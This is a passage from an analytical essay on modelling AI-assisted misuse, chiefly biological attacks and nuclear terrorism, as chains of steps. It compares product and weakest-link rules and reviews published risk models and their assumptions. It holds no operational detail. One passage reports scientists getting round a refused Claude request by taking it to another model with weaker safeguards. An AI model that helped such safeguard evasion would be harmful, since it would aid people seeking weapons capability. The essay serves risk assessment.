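*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, which corresponds to r between about −1.2 and −0.14. This range runs from near the geometric mean to a little beyond the harmonic mean, well short of a strict weakest-link rule. But capital and labour are very broad categories, so the range is weak evidence about the steps of any particular project.

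Even under a strict weakest-link rule, a weak step limits output less if people can shift effort between steps. Suppose the five numbers in the chain are now the speeds at which someone does five tasks, and final output equals the output of the slowest task. With equal time for each task, final output is 0.1. If the person instead spends about 65 percent of the time on the fifth task and divides the rest so that all five tasks have equal output, final output rises to 0.32. This is the harmonic mean of the speeds, and Jones (2007) derives the same result for an economy that allocates its resources optimally.

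In this version, help with the easy tasks does increase output, because it frees time for the hard one. Setting the first four speeds to 1 raises output from 0.32 to 0.36.

Erdil and Besiroglu show how large this effect could be in an economy. Suppose that AI supplies unlimited input to 90 percent of tasks, and that r is −1. If people stayed at their old tasks, output would rise tenfold. If they all moved to the remaining 10 percent, it would rise a hundredfold. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that assuming unlimited input can exaggerate the result, and that they have no good information on how large the remaining share would be. The figures do not carry over to a chain of probabilities, since no step's chance of success can exceed 100 percent. Still, an actor who saves a month on one step can use it to improve another.

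### Small improvements over many steps

An AI system may make an actor slightly more reliable at every step instead of much better at one. In a long chain, the effect can be very large. Suppose a chain has 32 equally hard steps, the number of steps in the practice network attack that Anterola and colleagues use as evidence.

| Quality of each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.4% |
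| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 72% |

Raising the quality of each of 32 steps from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies it by 1.1, so the chance of a perfect run rises by a factor of 1.1 to the 32nd power, or about 21. An actor with a quality of 0.90 can expect 3.2 failures in 32 steps, so a perfect run is unlikely. At 0.99, the expected number is 0.32, and most runs have no failures. To have an even chance of finishing, the actor needs a quality of about 0.979 at every step.

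A step-level test could easily miss an improvement of this kind. If an evaluator tested one step with 20 people in each group, about 18 would pass without help and about 20 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Missing it would hardly matter under the weakest-link rule, because overall success would rise only from 90 to 99 percent. Under the product rule, the same improvement would turn an actor who nearly always fails into one who usually succeeds.

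An analyst who divides the chain into fewer or more steps has to adjust the step qualities to match, as with the waiter's job in the previous section. A real chain will also have some steps that are much harder than others. If one of the 32 steps has a quality of 0.01, improving the other 31 from 0.90 to 0.99 raises overall success nineteenfold, but only from 0.04 to 0.7 percent.

### When help adds little

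Help on a step that was already easy adds little in relative or absolute terms. If the step's quality is already 0.9, perfect help multiplies the whole task's chance of success by at most 1.11 and adds at most ten percentage points.

Economic growth offers a rough parallel. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that American private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no tasks beyond those automated by 1950. Most of the gain came from extending machines to new tasks rather than improving them at the same ones. The figure is preliminary, and its precision is doubtful because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated and when. For misuse, the corresponding event would be an AI system starting to help with a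 step where it had previously been useless.

In a second case, some other step in the chain is close to impossible. If that step has a quality of 0.001, overall success cannot exceed 0.1 percent however good the rest becomes, but the proportional gain is still q′/q. The help adds nothing only if the other step has a quality of exactly zero. Evidence that a step is very hard is therefore a reason to expect a small absolute gain from help on another step, but not a small proportional gain.

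More generally, the absolute gain is small whenever the other steps are unlikely to all succeed, even if none of them is close to impossible. The gain, (q′ − q) × R, can never exceed R, so the first four premises of the argument in the opening section support the fifth if "rises little" refers to percentage points, but not if it refers to proportions. In the five-step chain, an AI system that helps with only one step can multiply the chance of success by ten, which is consistent with the O-ring model.

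Which measure matters more depends on the decision. Someone judging whether a particular person is likely to succeed needs the absolute chance. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm from each success. If the chance rises from 0.01 to 0.05 percent, the absolute gain is only 0.04 percentage points, but expected harm is five times as large when the other two numbers stay the same. Whether that is tolerable depends on how large the expected harm was before the increase.

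An attacker's target can also have weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links slow the economic benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks", because damage to a single link can be very harmful. A factory needs power, parts and staff, and the loss of any one can stop production. An attacker may have to complete every step of a long project to break just one of those links. Weak links in the project therefore make success less likely, but a success does more harm when the target has weak links too.

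## Published models of misuse as a chain of steps

Analysts modeled attacks as chains of steps before misuse of language models became a concern. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by risk using an *event tree*, a diagram that branches at every step of an attack and gives each branch a probability. An event tree applies the product rule, multiplying the probabilities along a path to get the chance of reaching its end.

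The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concluded that event trees alone are not enough to model terrorism. One difficulty is that attackers can look at the defences and choose another path, so the right probabilities may change once a government acts on them. The report also pointed out that the numbers and rankings depended on the assumptions behind each of the model's many steps. Later models are simpler and easier to check, but most of their inputs are still judgements.

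### Powerful and weak actors

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether a biological event would more likely come from amateurs, disaffected researchers or governments. In their model, an actor must pass N independent steps. The chance of passing each step depends on the actor's *power*, a single number representing everything that makes one actor more capable than another. This chance rises with power along an S-shaped curve, so very weak actors almost always fail a step, very strong ones almost always pass it, and extra power makes the most difference in between.

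Sandberg and Nelson also assume that actors' power follows a *power law*, as large fortunes roughly do. Each time the power threshold doubles, the number of actors above it falls by the same fraction, so weak actors far outnumber strong ones.

They find that if an event did occur, the perpetrator would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

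An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors who pass each step with probability 0.1, 100 middling actors who pass with probability 0.4, and one strong actor who passes with probability 0.95. The table gives the expected number of successes if everyone tries once.

| Number of steps | 10,000 weak actors | 100 middling actors | 1 strong actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
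| 4 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 100 | 16 | 0.90 |

The strong actor accounts for 64 percent of the expected successes when there are six steps, but the weak actors account for 86 percent when there are only two. The expected total also rises, from about 1.2 to 117. A finding about who the perpetrator would be, given that an event has happened, does not show this increase.

Qureshi and colleagues use this result to argue that ESM3 effectively shortens the chain because it eases four of the seven steps. Removing a step has the same effect as making everyone certain to pass it. For the weak actor in the example, removing two steps multiplies the chance of success by 100, but raising the quality of those steps from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies it by only four. Easing four steps is therefore equivalent to removing them only if the help is nearly perfect.

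When the steps differ in difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one is the main limit on an actor. The logistic function, a common S-shaped curve, makes this easy to check:

q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − x))

Here x is the actor's power and d is the difficulty of the step. An actor whose power equals the step's difficulty passes it half the time. In an example with five steps, four have a difficulty of 1 and one has a difficulty of 5.

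| Actor's power | Quality at each easy step | Quality at the hard step | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 87% |

The chance of passing all five steps stays fairly close to the chance of passing the hard one. The weakest-link rule is therefore a reasonable approximation to the product rule when one step is much harder than the rest, though it overstates the weakest actor's chance of success as 12 percent instead of 7.

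Both curves are assumptions, and the few attempted biological attacks on record provide very little data to fit them to. The answer can depend on the curves' exact shape. If the middling actors in the first example passed each step with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, they would account for most of the successes in the six-step chain. The model is more persuasive about the direction of the change, because removing a step always increases the chance of success proportionally more for people who were likely to fail that step than for people who were likely to pass it.

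Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, accepts that misuse is a chain of steps but argues that one step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than those before it, and that AI does not make that step easier. On this view, only well-resourced actors who set out to do harm could cause a global catastrophe, so governments should focus on detecting large programmes instead of restricting what huge numbers of people can buy or read.

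Montague presents this as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, and reads them as saying that weak actors together pose most of the danger. In their summary, Sandberg and Nelson say this only about chains with few steps, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A more serious problem is that Montague offers the model "in the absence of empirical data" and uses multiples such as "a million times harder", which are not probabilities and so can't be entered in the product. The argument also covers only global catastrophes and does not rule out smaller attacks by weaker actors.

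### The same steps with and without AI

Walsh's *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (2024) adds AI to the chain by pairing each scenario with a copy in which the actor also has an AI system. The risk of each scenario is its probability multiplied by its consequence. AI increases the risk if it raises either number without lowering the other by as large a factor.

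Walsh divides a scenario into five steps, from forming the idea to carrying out the attack. Walsh rates the time, money, knowledge and resources an unskilled actor would need for each step, and the safeguards in the way. Walsh then rates the actor's relative chance of success as high for forming the idea, low for the next three steps and medium for the last.

Walsh would worry if a step's rating rose from low to medium or high, or from medium to high. A step already rated high has little room to rise, so AI's effect on the hard steps may be more important to analyse than its effect on ideas. This fits the 1/q limit on proportional gains in the previous section.

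Walsh describes the ratings as "judgements made by the author alone", and they changed between drafts. An earlier version of the paper had six steps, three with a high chance of success. One of those three placed four low demands and one medium demand on the actor. In the later version, a step with the same five ratings has a low chance of success. The two steps cover different work, but Walsh evidently did not use a fixed rule to derive the chance of success from the demands.

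Walsh also applies the method to scores from OpenAI's five-task experiment with GPT-4, in which graders rated the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Walsh uses the scores as stand-ins for the quality of each step, draws one at random for each task, multiplies the five together, and repeats this 10,000 times.

The average product is 0.005 without the language model and 0.017 with it, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or a factor of 3.4. For a notional attack that would kill 100,000 people, expected deaths rise from 500 to 1,700. Raising each of five steps from about 0.35 to 0.44 would be enough to produce the same change.

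The 3.4 is not a reliable estimate of danger. As Walsh acknowledges, the RAND Corporation and later OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between planning with a language model and planning without one. Multiplying the scores does not strengthen that evidence, because it compounds the random error in each average along with any real effect.

The scores also measure how complete a plan was, not how likely it was to work. A 10 meant that the participant had included every key step. If every step is necessary, a plan that includes only half of them will fail every time, not half the time. Half of the participants were experts and half were students, so the average scores describe a mixture of the two groups rather than a typical member of either. Walsh clearly distinguishes making a plan from carrying it out, and the calculation is best read as a demonstration of the method.

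As a simplification, Walsh gives both scenarios in a pair the same steps, because the AI tools of mid-2024 could not reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. A system that could do either would have the much larger effect that Sandberg and Nelson describe, but this method would need a different chain of steps to show it.

Walsh also holds the consequence fixed, but warns that it is not independent of the probability. A more ambitious plan may be less likely to succeed but do more harm if it does, and a more severe outbreak may provoke a stronger public health response. An actor who used AI help to attempt something more ambitious, as Kremer's better workers do, could have the same chance of success as before but pose a higher risk.

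Comparisons with and without AI also have to count the time each method takes. In Walsh's example, a machine-learning method for improving antibodies beat a traditional method nearly 29-fold, but the researchers had spent more than a year developing it and did not check how far the traditional method would have got with extra rounds of work. On a second, very similar task, the version of the machine-learning method that had done best on the first did worst and was no better than the traditional method.

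### From a test result to an annual probability

Walsh's calculation covers only one attempt by one unspecified actor. In the GovAI report (2025), Luca Righetti also accounts for the number of people who might try. He starts from a hypothetical test result and calculates how much more likely an epidemic would become.

In a randomised trial, the hypothetical AI system enables another 10 percent of science graduates to do the laboratory part of a project. It also helps people produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The modelled outcome is an epidemic caused by one person or a very small group, which Righetti calls a lone wolf attack. The model excludes states, larger organisations and attacks that do not spread.

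The model has six inputs. Where a table cell has three figures, they are for people with laboratory PhDs in biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else, in that order.

| Input | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Same |
| Share able to do the laboratory part | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
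| Share caught or stopped | 67% / 33% / 33% | Same |
| People who would try in a year, per million | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Share of attacks that become an epidemic | 20% | Same |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same |

Six subject-matter experts and five *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records, reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The next table shows the results before any safeguards, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. The reviewers' figures are medians.

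| Output | Without the AI system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual probability, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The annual probability rises to about seven times its previous level, an increase of less than one percentage point. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If AI also helped people discover new pathogens, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year, with a range of 3,000 to 984,000.

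Righetti's ranges are very wide. Without the AI system, the top of the range for the annual probability is 70 times the bottom, a factor ten times as large as the estimated sevenfold increase from AI. The sevenfold increase need not be as uncertain, because an error that affects both columns equally, such as overestimating the share of attacks that become epidemics, cancels when one column is divided by the other.

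The reviewers gave lower probabilities but still arrived at a sixfold increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be, because they were reviewing Righetti's analysis and may have stayed close to its numbers.

Only two of the six inputs change. One is the share of people able to do the laboratory part. A trial could measure this share for the people who take part, but Righetti has to judge how a result for science graduates would carry over to PhDs and people with no science degree.

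The other is the number of people who try, which doubles for every group except PhDs. An uplift trial cannot measure this change, because it depends on whether more people would try if success looked more likely. If the number stayed the same, the annual probability in the AI scenario would be 40 to 50 percent lower, using the table's central values. Much of the estimated increase therefore comes from additional attempts rather than a higher chance of success per attempt.

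The share caught or stopped is harder to interpret. It is the same in both columns, although help with planning is one of the system's two abilities and could include help with avoiding detection. It also implies that trained biologists are twice as likely to be stopped as people with no training. If the row does give the share stopped, the central values multiply to about 2.4 percent a year in the AI scenario. If it instead gives the share who get through, the product is about 1.4 percent, which is closer to the published 1.0. Neither product has to match exactly, since Righetti's results come from simulations that draw each input from a range.

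Righetti bases the inputs on historical cases, rates of comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews, and says that any single assessment "relies heavily on subjective judgement". An online calculator lets readers replace the inputs with their own, so two people who disagree about the risk can find out which input they disagree about. This is the model's main advantage over an overall verdict that the risk is high or low.

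### Whether novices or skilled actors gain more

Righetti's figures for the laboratory part give a different answer depending on the measure.

| Group | Share able, before and after | Proportional gain | Gain in percentage points | Additional people able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20% to 40% | 2 | 20 | 30,000 |
| Science graduates | 1% to 11% | 11 | 10 | 2 million |
| Everyone else | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 million |

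The less skilled groups gain far more in proportion, but the PhDs gain most in percentage points. Kremer's positive cross derivative widens the percentage-point gap if the PhDs are also better at the remaining steps. Suppose a PhD would complete those steps half the time and a science graduate one time in ten. Help with the laboratory part then adds ten percentage points to the PhD's chance of overall success and one to the graduate's. The proportional gains are still 2 for the PhD and 11 for the graduate.

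Sandberg and Nelson's S-shaped curve leads to a similar pattern when help improves every step. Suppose an actor has the same quality, q, at all N steps, the curve is logistic, and an AI system adds a little power. The chance of overall success is qᴺ. As power increases, it grows at a proportional rate of N(1 − q), which is highest for the weakest actors. Its rate of growth in absolute terms is

N(1 − q) × qᴺ

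The gain in percentage points is largest when q = N/(N + 1), where q is the quality of each step and N is the number of steps. In a chain of six steps, the actor who gains most therefore has a quality of about 0.86 and already succeeds about 40 percent of the time. For a beginner with a quality of 0.1, the chance of success grows about six times as fast in proportion, but it starts at one in a million.

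But skilled actors do not always gain more in absolute terms. Both calculations assume that the help leaves a large difference in skill. If an AI system brought everyone up to 0.9 on the laboratory part, the PhDs would gain 70 percentage points on that step and the science graduates 89. The science graduates would then gain more in both absolute and relative terms, unless their weakness at the other steps held them back.

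The total danger also depends on the size of each group. Before allowing for people who are caught, PhDs make up about half of the capable people who try in a given year in Righetti's first scenario, and about a tenth in the second. The likely perpetrator becomes less skilled and the pool much larger, as Sandberg and Nelson predict for a shorter chain, although here the chain keeps all its steps.

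Sandberg and Nelson consider other actors as well as Righetti's lone actors. In an article that Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, complain that AI companies and those around them focus too much on the lone wolf, which "leaves state-based and terrorist group threats dangerously under-examined". The cross derivative partly supports their complaint, because an organised group may already be good at most steps. A successful state programme might also do more harm than a lone actor, but a model with one figure for deaths cannot represent that difference.

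Some evidence on skilled users appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*). All five cases in the company's threat report involved scientists, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). In one case, a group took a request that Claude had refused to another AI model with weaker safeguards.

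The cases show that trained people seek AI help with sensitive biology, but not whether anyone intended harm or how much the help improved the work. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that "it is not possible to determine" what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. Some of the scientists had hidden their identity or location, which could mean that they were concealing a weapons programme or just that they were in blocked countries and wanted the best tools.

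Five cases that a company chose to publish also can't show what share of the people who misuse its models are skilled. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such institutions employ trained researchers, so a search there would find few novices even if many novices were misusing the models elsewhere.

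## Repeated attempts, alternative routes and correlated steps

Premise 1 assumes that one failed step ends the project, but the scientists whose request Claude refused took it to another AI model. An actor may also retry a step, and someone who is good at one step may be good at the others. All three change the product in premise 2, though a defender of the argument has replies.

### Retries

If a step has quality q and the actor can try it k times, with every try independent of the rest, the chance of at least one success is

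1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Trying a step k times is like having k pilots instead of the two in Kremer's backup-pilot example. If each try independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is about 65 percent.

The five-step chain from earlier, with qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, succeeds 3.24 percent of the time if the actor gets one try at each step. Ten tries at the fifth step alone raise this to 21 percent, and ten tries at every step raise it to 65 percent.

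Retries can also change which step is the bottleneck. An actor is more likely to pass a step with a 10% chance of success per try and ten tries than a step with a 50% chance and only one try. A test that gives everyone a single try could therefore identify the wrong bottleneck.

Help with a step is worth less if the actor can retry the step. Doubling a step's quality from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the chance of passing it in one try, but with ten tries the chance rises only from 65 to 89 percent. The exception is a step so hard that the actor is likely to fail even after ten tries. Doubling its quality from 0.001 to 0.002 still roughly doubles the chance of passing it in ten tries, from 1 to 2 percent.

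An AI system might also make each try quicker. Someone with time for twenty tries instead of ten, at a quality of 0.1, succeeds 88 percent of the time, almost as often as someone with ten tries at double the quality. A test that records only the first try would show no uplift.

A defender can reply that tries cost money and time, and that failures attract attention. Suppose every failed try has a chance c of ending the project, because the money runs out or somebody notices. An actor who otherwise never gives up succeeds with probability

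q ÷ (q + (1 − q)c)

When q is 0.1, this is 36 percent if c is 0.2 and 18 percent if c is 0.5, however patient the actor is.

Repeated attempts may also fail for the same reason, as when a baker whose oven runs far too hot burns every cake. Suppose 10 percent of people pass a step on their first try. If everyone has a one in ten chance on each try, ten tries raise the pass rate to 65 percent. If one person in ten always passes and the others never do, the rate stays at 10 percent. If half the people can never pass and the other half succeed one time in five, ten tries raise the rate to 45 percent. An evaluator can't tell these cases apart without letting people try again.

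This reply is weaker if the AI system can work out that the oven is too hot. Chan and colleagues list troubleshooting among the main things a lone actor gains from AI, and good troubleshooting removes the cause of a repeated failure.

### Alternative routes

An actor who can't do a step may also drop it, buy its result, recruit someone to do it or choose a simpler project. Dropping a step shortens the chain, which in Sandberg and Nelson's model helps weak actors most.

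*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), by the Harvard nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn, gives a worked example of a chain with alternative routes. It divides an attempt into three stages and allows four routes through the first. Bunn calls the numbers one plausible set.

| Route through the first stage | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
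| A | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives the first stage a quality of 0.2. The other two stages have qualities of 0.4 and 0.7, so an attempt succeeds 5.6 percent of the time.

If a group always took the best route, the first stage would have a quality of 0.3 and the attempt would succeed 8.4 percent of the time. If it could try all four routes, and they failed independently, the first stage's quality would rise to 0.57 and the attempt's chance of success to 16 percent. Bunn expects groups to choose the method they think most likely to work, so the fixed shares in the middle column are a simplification.

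Assuming that a fixed share of attempts takes each route gives misleading results when a route changes. If a government closed route B completely, the chance of success at the first stage in Bunn's model would fall from 0.20 to 0.11, because 30 percent of attempts would still take the closed route. A group that noticed and switched to A or C would still have a 0.20 chance. If an AI system instead raised the chance of success on route D from 0.05 to 0.5, the first-stage chance in the model would rise to 0.29, but a group that switched to D would have a 0.5 chance.

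In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) share the National Academies' worry that attackers adapt, unlike the parts of a nuclear reactor, whose failure rates analysts can treat as fixed. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to other attacks that killed as many people. Bunn also expects adversaries to respond to better security by recruiting more people and improving their tactics, although the equations don't include this.

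One reply is that an alternative route has steps of its own. Recruiting a specialist means finding one who is able, willing and discreet. If recruitment works three times in ten, it triples the actor's chances at a step with a quality of 0.1 but doesn't help at a step with a quality of 0.5. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the political scientist John Mueller points out that any accomplice might betray the group or supply something useless.

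A second reply is that simpler projects usually do less harm. If someone abandons a catastrophic plan for a modest one, that isn't evidence that catastrophe is easy to cause. Mueller writes that terrorists have consistently preferred weapons they know and understand, and that every attack since 2001 had used conventional means. The metal detectors are a weak counterexample, because the hijackers moved between attacks of roughly similar scale.

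If people choose between projects, AI help can change which one they attempt. Suppose an ambitious project would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 1 percent chance of success, while a simple one would do 10 units and has a 50 percent chance. The expected harm is 10 units for the ambitious project and 5 for the simple one. If an AI system raises the ambitious project's chance of success to 5 percent, its expected harm rises to 50 units. That is five times as much as before for someone who was already attempting it, and ten times as much for someone who switches from the simple project. Kremer's firms make a similar choice when they decide how many tasks to attempt.

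### Correlated steps

Even if every step is necessary and nobody gets a second try, multiplying average step qualities can give the wrong overall chance of success. Suppose 1 percent of actors have a quality of 0.9 at each of five steps, and the other 99 percent have a quality of 0.1. The average quality at every step is 0.108, and multiplying the five averages gives 0.0015 percent. But the skilled actors succeed 59 percent of the time, so they alone bring the true average to 0.59 percent, about 400 times higher.

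The next table follows the actors through the chain.

| Step | Skilled share of the actors who reach it | Average quality of the actors who reach it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.108 |
| Second | 8% | 0.167 |
| Third | 45% | 0.460 |
| Fourth | 88% | 0.804 |
| Fifth | 99% | 0.888 |

The figures in the last column are the conditional qualities that Anterola and colleagues use, and they multiply to 0.59 percent. An evaluator who tested each of the five steps separately on a random sample of actors would get 0.108 every time and see no sign that anything was wrong.

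A defender can reply that the correlation raises the danger without AI, not the amount that AI adds. This example strongly supports that reply. Suppose an AI system brings everyone up to 0.9 on the first step. The overall chance of success rises only from 0.591 to 0.599 percent, because the skilled actors gain nothing and the others still have four steps at 0.1. The average quality of the first step rises from 0.108 to 0.9, so an estimate based on that average would wrongly show overall success becoming about eight times as likely.

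When people who are good at one step tend to be bad at another, multiplying the average qualities overstates the danger, whereas it usually understates it. Take a chain of two steps in which half the actors have qualities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half have 0.1 and 0.9. Each step has an average quality of 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives a 25 percent chance of success, but every actor's chance is 9 percent. The averages also understate the uplift from AI. A system that brings everyone up to 0.9 on the first step raises that step's average by a factor of 1.8, but it raises overall success from 9 to 45 percent, a factor of five, because half the actors were weak only at that step.

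Which case is closer to the truth probably depends on the steps. Skills in two kinds of laboratory work may well be positively correlated, unlike the broad cognitive and manual skills that Benzell and Myers compare.

The best defence of premise 2 is to multiply separately for each type of actor and then average the results. This gives the right answer in both examples, but an evaluator must test the *same people* on all the steps and know how common each type is among those who would attempt the project.

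### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

The calculations so far take the step qualities as given, but in practice somebody often has to guess them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that guessing and multiplying tends to produce numbers that are far too small. His example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and multiplied them to get about 2 percent. By the time Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent, while Silver's numbers implied 25 percent.

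Yudkowsky identifies three faults in this kind of reasoning.

1. People use unconditional probabilities. At the fifth stage they picture the candidate they know today, not one who has just won four times. Even those who know better adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.
2. They overlook other ways to reach the same result.
3. They prefer middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make anything look nearly impossible. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more.

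The first two are the same problems of correlation and alternative routes, in another setting. An analyst who pictures a typical actor at the fifth step in the table above would put the chance of success at 0.1, but for the actors who reach that step it is almost 0.9.

The third fault is that the forecaster guesses too low a chance for each stage, and the resulting error grows quickly with the number of stages. If the true conditional chance at every stage is 0.8 and someone guesses 0.5, the overall estimate is about 17 times too low after six stages and about 12,000 times after twenty. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, adds that such estimates may sound especially persuasive to people who have read about the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy.

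One surprising election is weak evidence against a method, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people for later revival, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he saw no serious alternative route. He agreed that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough, but he thinks working through the stages helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do.

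Kaufman also points out that businesses often estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step of a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the total. The method is harder to apply to misuse. A shop can count how many of the people who reached the checkout went on to pay, so its figures are already conditional on the earlier steps. Hardly anyone has comparable counts for the later steps of a biological attack.

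Psychologists have found the opposite error in experiments, where people overestimate the chance that everything in a series will happen. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their judgements of the series stayed too close to the chance of its parts. Someone making this error would overestimate the chance of passing seven steps with a quality of 0.9 each, which is only 48 percent.

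Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman popularized a more striking version of the error, the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. For example, someone commits the fallacy if they think "the cake collapsed because the cat jumped on the table" is more probable than "the cake collapsed". *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that 80 percent or more of judgements show the fallacy for some events, while it is very rare for others.

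Practice doesn't seem to eliminate people's tendency to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience with the separate events. Their estimates for the combinations tracked the true values better but were still too high. Someone who knows every step of a project well may therefore still be too confident that the whole project will work.

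The two errors are compatible because they come from different methods. People tend to overrate a plan's chance of success when they judge it as a whole, but they can easily underrate it when they guess a probability for every stage and multiply. The defender has a fair point, because a vivid story about a novice with a chatbot invites the first error and multiplication corrects it, although it can overcorrect.

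Estimates for alternative routes can also be too low or too high. Bar-Hillel's participants underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen, so people may not appreciate how much retries and extra routes help an actor. But the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that a long list of alternatives can also inflate an estimate. If someone guesses 5 percent for each of ten independent routes when the true figure is 0.5 percent, they will put the chance that at least one works at about 40 percent instead of about 5 percent.

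### Mueller's and Bunn's estimates

Nuclear terrorism is a rare case in which both a sceptic and a worried analyst published their numbers. Mueller, the sceptic, lists 20 obstacles a group would have to overcome in sequence. If the group has a 50 percent chance of overcoming each one, which Mueller describes as deliberately generous to the terrorists, its overall chance of success is less than one in a million. If the chance at each obstacle is one in three, the overall chance is less than one in three billion.

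In Bunn's model, an attempt has a 5.6 percent chance of succeeding at all three stages. Bunn assumes two capable groups, each with a 30 percent chance of making an attempt each year, or an average of six attempts a decade. The chance of at least one success is then 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years.

| | Mueller | Bunn |
|---|---|---|
| Stages multiplied together | 20 | 3 |
| Quality of each stage | 0.5, or one in three | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 |
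| Routes through the first stage | 1 | 4 |
| Chance of success per attempt | Under 1 in a million, or under 1 in 3 billion | 5.6% |
| Chance over a decade with six attempts | About 1 in 175,000, or 1 in 580 million | 29% |

Nearly all of the gap between Bunn's 5.6 percent and Mueller's one in a million comes from the number of stages and the qualities assigned to them. Each of Mueller's 20 obstacles would need a quality of about 0.87 to match Bunn's estimate, and each of Bunn's three stages would need a quality of about 0.01 to match Mueller's. Retries explain very little of the gap, because six attempts raise a small chance by a factor of six at most. Bunn's four routes don't explain it either, since their average quality is 0.2 and the best has only 0.3. Mueller's chance of 0.5 per obstacle is generous only if a group that has already cleared the earlier obstacles would have a lower chance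 of clearing the next one.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who had put the chance of an attack within a decade above 50 percent, answered Mueller in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009). He argues that some of the 20 steps are unnecessary and that a group would have to complete others before an attempt could begin, so those steps have a 100 percent success rate by definition. Removing a step with a quality of 0.5 doubles the estimated chance of success. Removing ten such steps would raise it from one in a million to about one in a thousand, still well below Bunn's figure.

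The objection about early steps partly depends on which groups each analyst counts. Bunn counts only significant attempts by groups with enough skill to have some chance of success. If a group wants to carry out an attack but can't assemble a team, Mueller counts it as a failure, while Bunn leaves it out. As the table of correlated steps showed, people who have passed the early steps are much more likely to pass the later ones, so both analysts could be right about the groups they have in mind, though Bunn's figure would then apply to very few groups.

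Downes and Hobbs report that expert estimates of the annual chance of nuclear terrorism differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two. This range somewhat overstates the disagreement, because Mueller's figure is for one attempt and Allison's is for a decade. Per attempt, Bunn's estimate is still about 60,000 times Mueller's higher figure and about 200 million times the lower one.

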